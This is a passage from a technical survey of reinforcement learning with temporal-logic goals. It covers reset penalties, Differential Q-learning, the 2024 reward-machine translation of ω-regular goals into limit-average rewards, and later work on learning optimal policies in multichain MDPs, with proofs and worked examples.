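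If the penalty for resetting is too small, the agent can earn more by resetting forever than by meeting the goal. Take the goal F (G a ∨ G F b) and two places between which the agent can travel. In the first, a repeatedly holds for 98 steps and then fails for one, and b never occurs. In the second, b occurs once every ten steps and a never holds for long. Only staying in the second place meets the goal, and it earns 0.1 per step. In the first place, the agent can bet on a, collect 97 rewards and reset just before a fails. This cycle takes 100 steps, including the reset, and earns 97 + c. With c = −1, that is 0.96 per step, so the agent resets forever and fails the goal. It chooses correctly only if c is below −87. If a held for 998 steps at a time, c would have to be below −897.

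Like the thresholds for ζ and γ_B, f_min depends on the unknown transition probabilities. So Kazemi and colleagues' theorem guarantees convergence to an optimal policy "for a suitable value of c".

The result also covers only policies that are memoryless on the product. Suppose the goal is F G a, and the agent can stay in a state with a or leave it at will. It might stay for one step and reset, then for two steps and reset, then for three, and so on. The resets become so rare that the average reward is as high as if the agent had stayed forever, but if a becomes false before each reset, the policy violates the goal. An optimality-preserving translation would have to exclude this policy as well. In practice this matters less, because the learning algorithm that Kazemi and colleagues use produces only memoryless policies.

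### Learning without a discount factor

That algorithm is Differential Q-learning, from Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020), in *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*. It keeps an estimate q for each action in each state, as ordinary Q-learning does, and also an estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After a step with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + max q′ − q

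where q′ ranges over the estimates for the next state. It then adds αδ to q and ηαδ to r̄, where α is the learning rate and η a positive constant. A positive error means that the step went better than expected, so both estimates rise.

Earlier methods calculated r̄ from the estimates of chosen reference states. On a queueing task with ten servers, Wan and colleagues found that the speed of such a method depended strongly on which of 88 state-action pairs was the reference, while Differential Q-learning worked well over a wide range of settings.

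Their convergence theorem has five conditions:

1. The MDP is communicating.
2. The Bellman equation for the average reward has only one solution, apart from adding a constant to all values.
3. The learning rates decrease appropriately.
4. The learner updates every action in every state infinitely often.
5. It does not update some of them infinitely more often than others.

Resets guarantee the first condition but not always the second. Consider the goal (F G a) ∨ (F G ¬a) in an environment with two states, one with a and one without, where the agent can stay or switch. Staying in either state forever earns an average reward of 1. The Bellman equation then requires only that the two states' values differ by no more than the reward lost by switching, so it has many solutions. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves convergence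 without the uniqueness condition, so its result covers this case.

A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent eventually leaves for good under every policy. The 2026 version of Kazemi and colleagues' work extends the translation to these MDPs, but only for goals that stay satisfied when a finite beginning is removed from a run, as well as when one is added. G F p meets this condition. F p does not, because p might hold only in a starting state to which the agent can never return, and a reset after leaving that state would erase a success that the agent cannot repeat.

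### Adding a second objective

The 2026 version also lets the agent maximise an ordinary average reward among the policies that are best for the temporal goal. Suppose the goal is to visit states labelled *a* infinitely often, and the agent earns 1 per step for staying in a state without *a*. It can meet the goal and earn an average of 1 by visiting *a* ever more rarely, but this takes unlimited memory. If it stays for a fixed number *k* of steps between visits, it earns an average of *k*/(*k* + 2), which is 0.99 for *k* = 198.

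The reward machine for this problem adds one bit of memory. While the bit is 0, the agent collects the ordinary reward. At each step, the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. Every reward is then lower than the worst ordinary one until the agent takes an accepting transition, so the agent has to show from time to time that it can still make progress on the goal. It can also reset the automaton or the bit, but for a large penalty.

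For any permitted loss ε, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough, the optimal memoryless policies on the product maximise the satisfaction probability and come within ε of the best average reward. If β then shrinks towards 0 while the agent follows the learned policy, the loss disappears. How small β and how large the penalty must be again depends on the transition probabilities.

In tests on seven small problems, with up to 896 product states, every learned policy met its goal with probability 1. The average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum on six of the problems and within 0.1 on the seventh.

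### Tests against discounted methods

For the main experiments, Kazemi and colleagues collected ten communicating MDPs with absolute liveness goals. They compared their method with ordinary Q-learning on two discounted schemes, the sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues and the two-factor scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. In the continuing setting, they drew 200 random parameter combinations for each method and problem, and trained with each for 10 million steps without resetting the environment. On many problems, every policy the discounted methods learned had satisfaction probability 0. The new method reached probability 1 on every problem with at least some of its combinations.

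Kazemi and colleagues take this as support for the idea that averaging suits continuing tasks better than discounting. But their method is also the only one of the three that can reset the automaton, and they explain that without this action a single run may never explore all the relevant states. The same action could be added to a discounted scheme, but nobody ran that comparison. The experiment therefore shows that resets of some kind are necessary, but provides little evidence about averaging.

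A second experiment let the discounted methods reset the environment, with parameters tuned by hand for speed. All three methods then learned optimal policies. The table gives average learning times in seconds for half of the problems.

| Problem | Product states | Average reward, no environment resets | Sink scheme | Two-factor scheme | Penalty c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 | −1 |
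| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 | −1 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 | −150 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 | −2 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 | −1 |

Across the ten problems, the average-reward method was the fastest on three and the slowest on three, including the two largest. This is a respectable result for an agent that has to recover from its own mistakes. The choice of the penalty c also matters in practice. The default of −1 was enough for eight problems, but *adverse* used −150, and a designer cannot determine that value from the goal.

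### The task that falls between the two results

The robot from the beginning of this report should charge again and again and never enter the stairwell, but neither translation alone handles both requirements. Theorem 2 handles avoiding the stairwell, and the method of Kazemi and colleagues handles repeated charging if the building is a communicating MDP. The two requirements together are not an absolute liveness goal, and resetting the automaton would let the robot erase the record of having entered the stairwell.

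The designer also cannot merge the two reward machines by giving a reward of 1 for each charge until the robot enters the stairwell and 0 from then on. This again favours frequent charging, so the robot would accept a 10% risk of entering the stairwell to charge twice as often. Once the machine records that the robot has entered the stairwell, it can never leave that state, so the product is non-communicating even if the robot can easily climb back up. The 2024 general translation handles such goals, but its products are usually not communicating either, so the convergence theorem for Differential Q-learning does not apply to them.

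## The 2024 translation of every ω-regular goal into limit-average rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), Xuan-Bach Le, Dominik Wagner, Leon Witzman, Alexander Rabinovich and Luke Ong prove that every ω-regular goal, including the robot's full task, has an optimality-preserving translation to a reward machine with limit-average rewards (Theorem 12). This answers yes to the first open problem of Alur and colleagues. The translation needs only the states, the actions, the labels and a deterministic Rabin automaton for the goal, and it has no parameter to tune. However, the number of machine states can grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

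### Why the reward needs memory

Reward machines are needed because an ordinary reward function R(s, a, s′) isn't enough, even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities. Proposition 4 proves this with the petrol station example. A car that refuels exactly once waits in s₀ for some time, drives to the station and back, and then waits in s₀ forever. The two-step drive doesn't affect the limit average, which is therefore R(s₀, a, s₀). A car that never leaves s₀ has the same limit average but never refuels. So if any successful policy maximises the reward, the policy of never leaving s₀ does too.

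The result also follows from the fact that some memoryless policy always maximises the limit average of an ordinary reward function. Every memoryless policy on the two original states fails at this task, so an ordinary reward function can't express it. The same is true of any goal that requires the agent to have memory.

Proposition 19 shows that ordinary reward functions can also fail for G F c, a goal that no finite prefix affects. The MDP has four states and two adjustable probabilities.

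| State | Action | What happens | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | a | to s₁ with probability p₁, otherwise to s₂ | none |
| s₀ (start) | b | stays with probability p₂, otherwise to s₃ | none |
| s₁ | a | stays forever | c |
| s₂ | a | stays forever | none |
| s₃ | b | returns to s₀ | c |

Suppose some reward function R preserved optimality for all values of p₁ and p₂.

1. Set both probabilities to 1. Always choosing a succeeds, and always choosing b leaves the agent in s₀ forever, so it fails. The rewards must therefore satisfy R(s₁, a, s₁) > R(s₀, b, s₀).
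2. Lower both probabilities slightly. Always choosing b now succeeds with certainty, because the agent keeps returning from s₃, while a succeeds only with probability p₁. But the limit averages have hardly changed, so a still earns more.

For example, if each c gives a reward of 1 and p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, always choosing a earns 0.9 on average, and always choosing b earns about 0.09.

This failure has a different cause from the one in Proposition 4. The agent needs no memory here, and a designer who knew p₁ and p₂ could reward the better action. A designer who doesn't know them has to keep the reward for staying in s₀ low in case b never leads out of s₀, and the reward is then also low if b leads to s₃ only rarely. A machine with memory can raise this reward after the first visit to s₃, which proves that b can lead there.

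### One action per state

Le and colleagues first assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. The designer can then find all the accepting end components of the product MDP. An obvious reward is 1 for every step the agent spends in one of them.

Their two-state example from the first section, where the goal is to visit s₁ infinitely often, shows why this fails. The agent can go to s₁ and back with action a, or loop at s₀ with action b. If it loops forever, it never leaves the accepting end component, so it would receive the full reward of 1 per step without ever visiting s₁.

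To prevent this, the machine rewards only agents that commit to one action in each state. An accepting end component is simple if it permits exactly one action in each of its states. An agent that stays in such a component must take that action, so it almost surely visits every state of the component infinitely often and meets the goal. In the example, the only simple accepting component requires action a in both states.

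Every accepting end component contains a simple one. Suppose a state v of the component has several available actions, and let g be a state that the Rabin pair requires the run to visit infinitely often.

1. Choose a path from v to g that doesn't return to v, and keep only its first action at v. If v is g itself, any of the actions will do.
2. Drop all states that the agent can no longer reach from v. The state g remains, and no forbidden state has been added, so the smaller set is still accepting.
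3. The set is also still connected. Every remaining state had a path to v in the original component. Cut off at its first arrival in v, that path uses none of the deleted actions.

Repeating these steps leaves one action per state.

### The machine when the possible transitions are known

A target state is a product state that belongs to at least one simple accepting component. The designer makes a numbered list of simple accepting components that together contain every target state. The list needs at most |S| · |Q| components, where |Q| is the number of automaton states. If a target state appears in several components on the list, the lowest-numbered one determines its required action.

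The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and has one extra state, ⊥. It gives a reward of 1 for every step that starts in a target state. If the agent takes any action other than the required one there, the machine moves to ⊥ and gives no reward from then on.

Where components overlap, their numbering determines which one the agent must follow. If an agent following component 5 reaches a state that also belongs to component 2, it must switch to component 2, whose actions never lead out of it. The component number can fall but never rise, so an agent that always takes the required action eventually settles in a single component.

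For the petrol station, the only target state is (s₀, q₁), where the car is back home after one visit, and the required action there is a.

| Machine state | Car at | Action | Reward | Next machine state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | s₀ | a | 0 | q₀ |
| q₀ | s₀ | b | 0 | q₁ |
| q₁ | s₁ | b | 0 | q₁ |
| q₁ | s₀ | a | 1 | q₁ |
| q₁ | s₀ | b | 1 | ⊥ |
| ⊥ | either | any | 0 | ⊥ |

The car receives one last reward when it leaves for a second visit, but a single reward doesn't affect the limit average. The limit average is 1 if the car refuels once and then stays at home, and 0 otherwise.

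By Theorem 9, this machine preserves optimality for all transition probabilities that allow exactly the given transitions. In the leaking loop, for instance, the agent's action can lead out of the loop, so the loop is not an end component and never earns a reward. The machine is the same whether the leak is 0.001 or 0.00001.

It is unclear whether a program can find a suitable list in polynomial time, so Le and colleagues also offer a version with fewer target states. The designer first computes a set of accepting end components that together contain every state that belongs to any accepting end component. Known graph algorithms do this quickly. The designer then finds one simple component inside each. An agent that enters one of the larger components can reach the simple one inside it, so the best achievable limit average is the same.

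### Recording transitions as they occur

The possible transitions are not known in advance, so the machine has to record them during the run. Its states have the form (q, f, E), where q is the automaton's state and E is the set of product transitions that have occurred so far. The flag f is either ⊤ (on) or ⊥ (off), and the machine gives no reward while f is off. The initial state is (q₀, ⊤, ∅).

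For every possible set E, the designer lists simple accepting components as before, but for a graph that contains only the transitions in E. An action counts as staying inside a component if all of the action's outcomes so far lie inside that component. The target states and required actions can therefore change whenever E grows.

For a step from (s, q), the machine gives a reward of 1 if the flag is on and (s, q) is a target state for the current E, and 0 otherwise. It then updates the flag and E according to these rules.

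| Transition | Flag before | Action | Flag after | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new | on or off | any | on | grows by one |
| already in E | off | any | off | unchanged |
| already in E | on | not the required one in a target state | off | unchanged |
| already in E | on | any other case | on | unchanged |

The leaking loop shows how the machine handles an incomplete graph. After the first round, E contains the whole loop but not the leak, so the loop counts as an accepting component and the agent earns 1 per step. When the leak finally occurs, the new transition shows that the loop's action can lead out, and the loop no longer counts as an accepting component. The dead state has none either, so the reward is 0 from then on and the limit average is 0. The alternative, which leads to a safe loop with probability 0.5, has limit average 0.5. The agent therefore chooses correctly however small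 the leak is.

Early rewards affect a learner even though they don't affect the limit average. With a leak of 0.00001, the expected average reward over the first 1,000 steps in the loop is still about 0.995.

The frequency of b also no longer matters. In a safe loop that shows b once every 100 steps, E contains the whole loop after one round, and every later step earns 1. *Steady* therefore has limit average 1 and *gamble* has 0.9. Likewise, if a robot should charge again and again and never enter the stairwell, a safe route earns 1 per step in the long run whether it passes the charger every ten steps or every thousand. A route with a 10% risk of entering the stairwell earns at most 0.9, because the automaton can't accept after a violation.

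### Recovery after a deviation

When the transitions were known, a deviation ended all rewards, but here a new transition turns the flag back on. Suppose that taking action a in state v has so far always returned the agent to v and met the acceptance condition, so a is the required action at v. The agent has also tried b once, which returned it to v. If the agent tries b again with the same result, the flag turns off. If a third attempt leads to a new state w, the flag turns back on, and the agent can earn rewards in an accepting component around w.

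Without recovery, this run would earn no more reward, even though the component at v may not be real. Action a might have a small chance of leading to a dead state, and if so, the agent was right to abandon it.

Recovery mainly affects runs in which the agent explores. A policy that takes only one action in each product state never turns the flag off, because E then contains no other action the machine could require. At least one optimal policy has this form.

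A reset returns the machine to (q₀, ⊤, ∅), so E describes only the current run. A learner may remember more from earlier episodes, but the rewards do not depend on that knowledge.

### The petrol station with nothing known

Suppose the car waits for one step, refuels, returns home and stays there.

| Step | Product state | Action | Transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (s₀, q₀) | a | new | 0 |
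| 2 | (s₀, q₀) | b | new | 0 |
| 3 | (s₁, q₁) | b | new | 0 |
| 4 | (s₀, q₁) | a | new | 0 |
| 5 and later | (s₀, q₁) | a | already in E | 1 |

The first step adds a loop at (s₀, q₀), but this loop isn't accepting, so the car earns nothing by repeating it. Step 4 adds the accepting loop at (s₀, q₁). The machine computes each reward from the transitions that were in E before the step, so the rewards start one step later.

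If the car leaves for the station again at step 8, it still earns 1 for that step. The transition is new, so the flag stays on. But the automaton moves to q₂, which it can never leave and which belongs to no accepting component, so all later rewards are 0. The flag never turns off in this example, because the car can deviate at (s₀, q₁) only once.

### Reward never overstates success

For a policy π, write avg(π) for its expected limit average under this machine and sat(π) for its satisfaction probability. Lemma 14 has two parts:

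1. avg(π) ≤ sat(π) for every policy π.
2. For every policy π, there is a policy π′ with sat(π) ≤ avg(π′).

The proof first shows that every run has limit average 0 or 1. There are finitely many product transitions, so E eventually stops growing. After that, the flag can go off but never come back on. If it goes off, all later rewards are 0. If it stays on but the agent never enters a target state again, the rewards are also 0. If it stays on and the agent enters a target state, the agent must take the required action there. No new transitions occur, so that action leads to another target state, and every later step earns 1. Therefore avg(π) is the probability that a run has limit average 1.

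To prove part 1, take a run with limit average 1.

1. From some point on, E no longer changes and the agent takes the required action at every step. The number of the component it follows can only fall, so the run settles in a single component C.
2. At least one state of C recurs infinitely often, and the agent takes the same action there each time. Every transition in E has occurred, so it has positive probability. Almost surely, each outcome of that action in E therefore also recurs infinitely often.
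3. The same applies to the states these outcomes lead to. Since C is connected, all of its states recur, and no others do.
4. The states of C satisfy the automaton's acceptance condition, so the run meets the goal.

The run may have earned rewards earlier in a component that turned out not to exist, but only for finitely many steps. An agent can't earn rewards forever in a component with an undetected exit, because it would almost surely take that exit at some point, which would add the transition to E.

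### The best policy loses nothing

For part 2, let E* be the set of all transitions that are actually possible, and take a list of simple accepting components for E*. The policy π′ follows π until the run first reaches a target state of E*, and from then on takes the action required by this list. E* is unknown, but the proof only needs π′ to exist.

1. Under π, a successful run almost surely settles in an accepting end component and visits all its states. That component contains a simple one, so the run reaches a target state of E*. Both policies behave identically until then, so π′ reaches a target state with probability at least sat(π).
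2. From then on, the run may move to components with lower numbers, but it finally settles in some component C and almost surely visits all its states. None of these states can belong to a component with a lower number, since the run would then have moved there.
3. In the states of C, the agent has therefore only ever taken C's own actions. It never visited a target state before the switch, and since then it has taken only required actions.
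4. When the run enters C, all of C's transitions are still new. The last new transition of the run therefore occurs inside C and turns the flag on.
5. After that, E contains only one action for each state of C, together with all its outcomes. Any simple component that includes a state of C must use that action and therefore coincides with C. So C is on the machine's list for the final E, the agent takes the actions it requires, and every later step earns 1.

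Every run that reaches a target state of E* therefore almost surely has limit average 1, so sat(π) ≤ avg(π′). C has to be the component in which the run settles. The published proof instead defines C as the first component the run enters, but overlapping components can still move the run to a lower number after that.

It also matters that π′ switches immediately. If π′ kept exploring after reaching a target state, E might then contain another action that has so far looked safe, and the machine's list might require that action instead of C's. An agent that kept following C would then lose its reward, although C is a real accepting component.

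### Near-optimal policies

Part 1 implies that the best achievable limit average is no higher than the best satisfaction probability, and part 2 implies that it is no lower. The two optimal values are therefore equal. Write V for this common value, and suppose that a policy π has avg(π) ≥ V − ε. By part 1,

sat(π) ≥ avg(π) ≥ V − ε

so π is also within ε of the best satisfaction probability. With ε = 0, this proves Theorem 12. If the best probability is 0.9 and a policy has limit average 0.88, for example, the policy meets the goal with probability at least 0.88. The thresholds from earlier sections, such as those for ζ and γ_B, have no counterpart here.

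The converse does not hold, since a policy can meet the goal with probability 1 and still earn an average reward of 0. In the two-state example, an agent that chooses between a and b at random in s₀ visits s₁ infinitely often with probability 1. But once all three transitions are in E, choosing b turns the flag off for good, and the limit average is 0. The translation still preserves optimality, because that only requires reward-optimal policies to be optimal for the goal. However, a policy's average reward is in general only a lower bound on its satisfaction probability. With the reachability machine in Theorem 2, the two are equal for every policy.

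### How this fits with the earlier impossibility results

Theorem 3 rules out only a single machine that reads just labels and works in every environment. Here the designer builds the machine for a given set of states and actions, and it reads whole transitions. It can therefore store every transition of any loop in the environment. Proposition 19 shows that reading whole transitions isn't enough without memory.

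Le and colleagues' machines are also slightly more general than those in the original open problem. Alur and colleagues' machines can use the whole transition to determine the reward, but they update their state from the next environment state alone. The 2024 construction also needs the action for its updates, because it has to record which state each action led to and whether the agent deviated. The positive answer to the first open problem is therefore for this wider class of machines.

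Theorem 8 excludes only robust reductions to robust specifications. The 2024 translation is a robust reduction, because near-optimal policies for the reward are near-optimal for the goal. But limit-average reward isn't a robust specification, so small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can still lead to a policy that fails. The bound on sat(π) holds for limit averages in the real environment, not in a learner's estimated model.

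Le and colleagues claim answers only to the first and fourth open problems. The second asks for a step-wise sampling-based reduction that works for every P, and their result also appears to answer the limit-average half of it, although they don't say so. Alur and colleagues had already shown that forming the product of an MDP and a reward machine is such a reduction and preserves optimality. Their definition allows the simulator to determine the new state from the old state, the action and the next environment state, so it also covers machines that read whole transitions. Combining the 2024 translation with this product turns any LTL goal into an ordinary limit-average reward function on a larger MDP, without using P.

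The sink scheme of Hahn and colleagues also leads to limit-average rewards, because reaching the sink is a reachability goal. However, its parameter has to suit P, which is unknown. Whether an optimality-preserving reduction to discounted rewards exists is a separate question.

### The size of the machine

The set E causes nearly all of the growth. A product transition consists of an environment state, an automaton state, an action and the next environment state, and these determine the next automaton state. There are therefore |S|² · |Q| · |A| conceivable product transitions, and E can be any subset of them. With the two values of the flag, the number of machine states is at most

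|Q| · 2 · 2^(|S|² · |Q| · |A|)

The petrol station has two environment states, three automaton states and two actions, which gives 24 conceivable transitions and up to 3 · 2 · 2²⁴ = 100,663,296 machine states. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, four machine states are enough.

| Example | Possible transitions known | Nothing known |
|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 4 | about 100 million |
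| 10 environment states, 4 actions, 3 automaton states | 4 | about 10³⁶² |

A run can reach only a small part of the petrol station's machine, because only eight product transitions can occur from the start and they can enter E only in certain orders. This leaves 28 machine states, all with the flag on. Combined with the car's position, they form 36 states, compared with 5 in the ordinary product. A program could create these states as they come up instead of storing the whole machine. The number of states can still grow exponentially in general, because an agent that can explore its environment in many orders can produce a very large number of different sets E.

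Partial knowledge also makes the machine smaller. A designer may know that a robot can't jump across the building, but not exactly which short moves it can make. E then has to record only the transitions that the designer hasn't ruled out. If each action in the second example has at most three conceivable outcomes, the number of transitions falls from 1,200 to 360 and the bound on the machine's size falls to about 10¹⁰⁹. The machine is still far too large to store.

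Le and colleagues conjecture that their machine for known transitions is as small as possible relative to the automaton. They don't prove a lower bound for the general case, so a much smaller general machine may exist. Their paper contains no experiments, and in 2026 Palasamudram and colleagues still described the approach as theoretical and unimplemented.

The construction also makes learning harder because its product with the environment can be a multichain MDP. The 2024 machine never removes transitions from E during a run, so the agent can't return to a machine state with a smaller E. Different runs may therefore end in closed regions with different average rewards, even if the environment itself is communicating. Le and colleagues knew of no earlier learning algorithm with guaranteed convergence for multichain MDPs with unknown transition probabilities. The reward machines of Kazemi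 and colleagues keep the product communicating without resetting the environment, but they handle only absolute liveness goals.

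## Learning optimal policies in the limit, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 translation produces a reward whose optimal policies are also optimal for the original goal for every P, but a learner still has to find one of them. No algorithm can guarantee finding one within a fixed number of samples, because limit-average rewards can express safety. Learning in the limit is a weaker guarantee. The algorithm outputs a policy after each round, and with probability 1 all its policies from some round on are optimal, though there is no way to know in advance which round that will be.

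Differential Q-learning does not have this guarantee for the translated problem. It uses a single estimate r̄ of the best average reward, which is suitable only if that average is the same from every state, and this need not hold in a multichain MDP. The learning algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* avoids this problem by going back to discounted rewards.

### Policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1

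A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ̄ < 1 such that the policy maximises the discounted sum for every γ with γ̄ ≤ γ < 1. David Blackwell studied such policies in 1962. Every finite MDP has a deterministic memoryless policy of this kind. The discounted sum of a fixed deterministic memoryless policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many of these policies, their ranking stops changing once γ is close enough to 1, and a policy ranked first from then on is Blackwell optimal.

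A policy π has an expected discounted sum of rewards, disc(π, γ). Multiplying this sum by 1 − γ gives a weighted average of the rewards, which for a memoryless policy tends to the limit average avg(π) as γ approaches 1. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore also has the best limit average, but a policy with the best limit average may not be Blackwell-optimal. For example, a robot that needlessly waits ten steps before going to its goal has the same limit average as one that leaves at once, but a smaller discounted sum for every γ.

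In 2023 Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik defined the Blackwell discount factor of an MDP as the smallest γ* such that, for every γ strictly between γ* and 1, every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In the *fast* and *slow* example, with a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and at every later step, γ* is the threshold from the section on the 2021 proof. It is about 0.999 for p = 0.5 and q = 0.001. A learner that isn't given q can't calculate γ* in advance, because γ* depends on q.

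### A sequence of discounted problems

Le and colleagues make γ rise without end. In round k = 1, 2, 3, … their Algorithm 1 calls any PAC algorithm for discounted rewards, with these settings:

discount factor γₖ = 1 − 1/k, permitted error 1/k, failure probability 1/k²

The round returns a policy πₖ. With probability at least 1 − 1/k², its discounted sum is within 1/k of the best.

For *fast* and *slow*, the values of (1 − γ) · disc(π, γ) change as follows.

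| Round k | γ | *fast* | *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.091 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.50025 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 0.99999 | 0.5 | 0.990 |

The two options tie in round 999, and *slow* is better from round 1,000 on. In round 1,000 the discounted sums are 500.25 for *slow* and 500 for the other option, and this gap of 0.25 is much larger than the permitted error of 0.001. So every round from then on produces the right choice unless the PAC algorithm fails, and the probability that it fails in any of these rounds is at most about 0.001.

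The general proof has to show that such a round exists in every finite MDP. It considers deterministic memoryless policies on the product of the environment and the reward machine.

1. There are finitely many of these policies, and at least one has the best limit average. Call it π* and its average w. Let Δ be the gap between w and the next-best average. If there is no other average, every policy is optimal and there is nothing to prove.
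2. For each policy, (1 − γ) · disc(π, γ) tends to avg(π). Since there are finitely many policies, some γ₀ < 1 exists beyond which the two differ by at most Δ/4 for all of them.
3. Take k so large that γₖ ≥ γ₀ and 1/k ≤ Δ/4, and suppose that the PAC algorithm succeeds in round k. Then disc(πₖ, γₖ) is at least disc(π*, γₖ) − 1/k.
4. Switching from averages to discounted sums and back costs Δ/4 each way, and the permitted error costs at most another Δ/4:

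avg(πₖ) ≥ (1 − γₖ) · disc(πₖ, γₖ) − Δ/4 ≥ (1 − γₖ) · disc(π*, γₖ) − Δ/2 ≥ w − 3Δ/4

5. No policy has an average strictly between w − Δ and w, so avg(πₖ) = w.

The expected number of rounds in which the PAC algorithm fails is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 it fails in only finitely many rounds. A failure probability of 1/k in round k would not be enough, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite.

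This proves that, almost surely, there is a round k₀ after which every πₖ has the best limit average (Theorem 16). Le and colleagues apply this theorem to the product with a reward machine and combine it with their translation to prove that an algorithm can learn every ω-regular goal in the limit (Theorem 18). This answers the fourth open question of Alur and colleagues.

The published proof treats the set of all memoryless policies as finite and ends with a bound of 4Δ/3, which is too large to rule out the second-best average. The version above corrects both errors. The PAC algorithm must return deterministic policies, as it does if it estimates the transition probabilities and solves the estimated MDP. Otherwise, the result can fail. Suppose the agent earns 1 per step in a safe loop, and a second action earns nothing and leads to a dead state. In round k, a policy that takes the second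 action with probability 1/k³ at each step has a discounted sum at most 1/k below the best, so the PAC algorithm may return it. But this policy almost surely ends in the dead state, so its limit average is 0, and this can happen in every round.

### Why discounting does no harm here

Theorem 1 of Alur and colleagues says that no single choice of rewards and γ works for every P. Algorithm 1 does not fix γ. For every P, its discount factor eventually passes the point beyond which nearly optimal discounted policies have the best limit average, and stays past it. The learner cannot detect when this has happened. If q is one in a million, the first 999,998 rounds favour *fast*, and their output looks the same as that of a learner that has already found the best policy.

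The proof uses only one property of the rewards, that each policy's normalised discounted value tends to the quantity the designer cares about. The two-factor scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues also has this property, since every memoryless policy's return tends to its satisfaction probability if γ approaches 1 much faster than γ_B. Setting γ_B = 1 − 1/k and γ = 1 − 1/k² in round k should therefore also give learning in the limit. Theorem 4 of Alur and colleagues converts the two discount factors into one, so a PAC algorithm can handle them. This variant needs only the ordinary product of the environment and the automaton, which has five reachable states for the petrol station instead of 36. So the rising discount factor makes learning in the limit possible without the large reward machine. The machine's advantage is that its rewards never change, so any algorithm for limit averages can use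 them.

Le and colleagues also discuss an older suggestion by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz to try ever larger guesses for the mixing time. For a fixed error ε, this leads to ε-optimal policies in the limit. Reaching exact optimality would require shrinking ε as the guesses grow, but the mixing time depends on ε, and it isn't clear how to coordinate the two.

Algorithm 1 is more a proof that optimal policies can be learned in the limit than a practical method. It starts every round from scratch, although Le and colleagues note that it could reuse the transition estimates from earlier rounds. The number of samples it needs also grows with the number of product states, which can be exponential in the size of the environment.

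### Average rewards in multichain MDPs

Since 2025, several groups have worked on average rewards in general MDPs, and any algorithm that came out of this could in principle replace Algorithm 1. The theory uses two equations. Let g(s) be the best limit average from state s, and let h(s) be a correction for the rewards the agent gains or loses before it settles. Then

g(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · g(s′)

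g(s) + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · h(s′) ]

where r(s, a) is the expected reward and the second maximum covers only actions that attain the first. The first equation concerns navigation, that is, steering towards the best region the agent can still reach. The second concerns performance inside a region. In a communicating MDP g is constant, so the first equation holds automatically.

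With the 2024 reward machine, most of the difficulty is in reaching an accepting end component. Every run has a limit average of 0 or 1, so g(s) is the maximum probability of getting an average of 1 from state s, and the first equation has the same form as the one for reaching such a component.

In *Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2025) speed up value iteration, which solves such equations by repeatedly applying the right-hand side. They measure the difficulty of navigation by the gain-dropping time T, the largest expected number of steps that any policy can spend on actions that lower the best average still achievable. In the *fast* and *slow* example, T is 1 because the agent can take *fast*, the only such action, only once. In a communicating MDP, T is 0.

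One of their methods uses the discount factor 1 − 1/n, the same schedule as in Algorithm 1. After 2n updates, the average reward of its policy is below the optimum by at most

(T + 1) · (71M + 2) / (n − 1)

where M depends on T and on how much the corrections h differ between states. M can be large even if T is small. In the example, *slow* forgoes about 1,000 steps of reward before it reaches the goal, and M is at least that large.

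Unlike Theorem 16, this result gives a rate. But Zurek and Chen assume that the program can compute each update exactly, which requires the transition probabilities. A learner that uses estimated probabilities loses the guarantee, since limit averages are not robust to small errors in these probabilities.

*Policy Gradient Algorithms in Average-Reward Multichain MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) studies methods that adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. A limit average can jump when an action's probability falls to 0, because this can change which regions the run can leave. Lee and Ryu therefore keep every action's probability at or above some α > 0. Policies that give every action positive probability all have the same closed regions, and the limit average changes continuously among them. Lee and Ryu prove that their method converges to the best policy among those that meet the minimum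 α. If P is unknown, the method needs a simulator that can start in any state, and the bound on the number of samples grows as 1/ε¹², or as 1/ε⁶ with step sizes that depend on an unknown constant.

This kind of permanent exploration often prevents an agent from achieving a temporal goal. On the 2024 reward machine, if every state has at least two actions, every policy that gives each action positive probability has limit average 0, as does the agent in the two-state example that chooses between a and b at random. A guarantee relative to these policies is then useless, even if the best policy overall has limit average 1.

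The simpler machine for reachability doesn't have this problem, but α matters there too. In the *fast* and *slow* example, a policy that chooses *fast* with probability α = 0.001 at each step reaches the goal with probability 0.75 when q is also 0.001. This probability gets close to 1 only if α is much smaller than q, which is unknown.

Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, come closest to what a learner needs. Their algorithm starts from John Bather's division of the states into groups that the agent can move around freely and states that it eventually leaves. Q-learning for average rewards runs inside each group and estimates the best average there. A second, undiscounted form of Q-learning then treats each group as a single state, where the agent can stay forever and collect the group's average or leave through an exit. Yu and Heidt prove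 that the estimates converge to the best averages and that, after a finite time, the resulting policies attain them.

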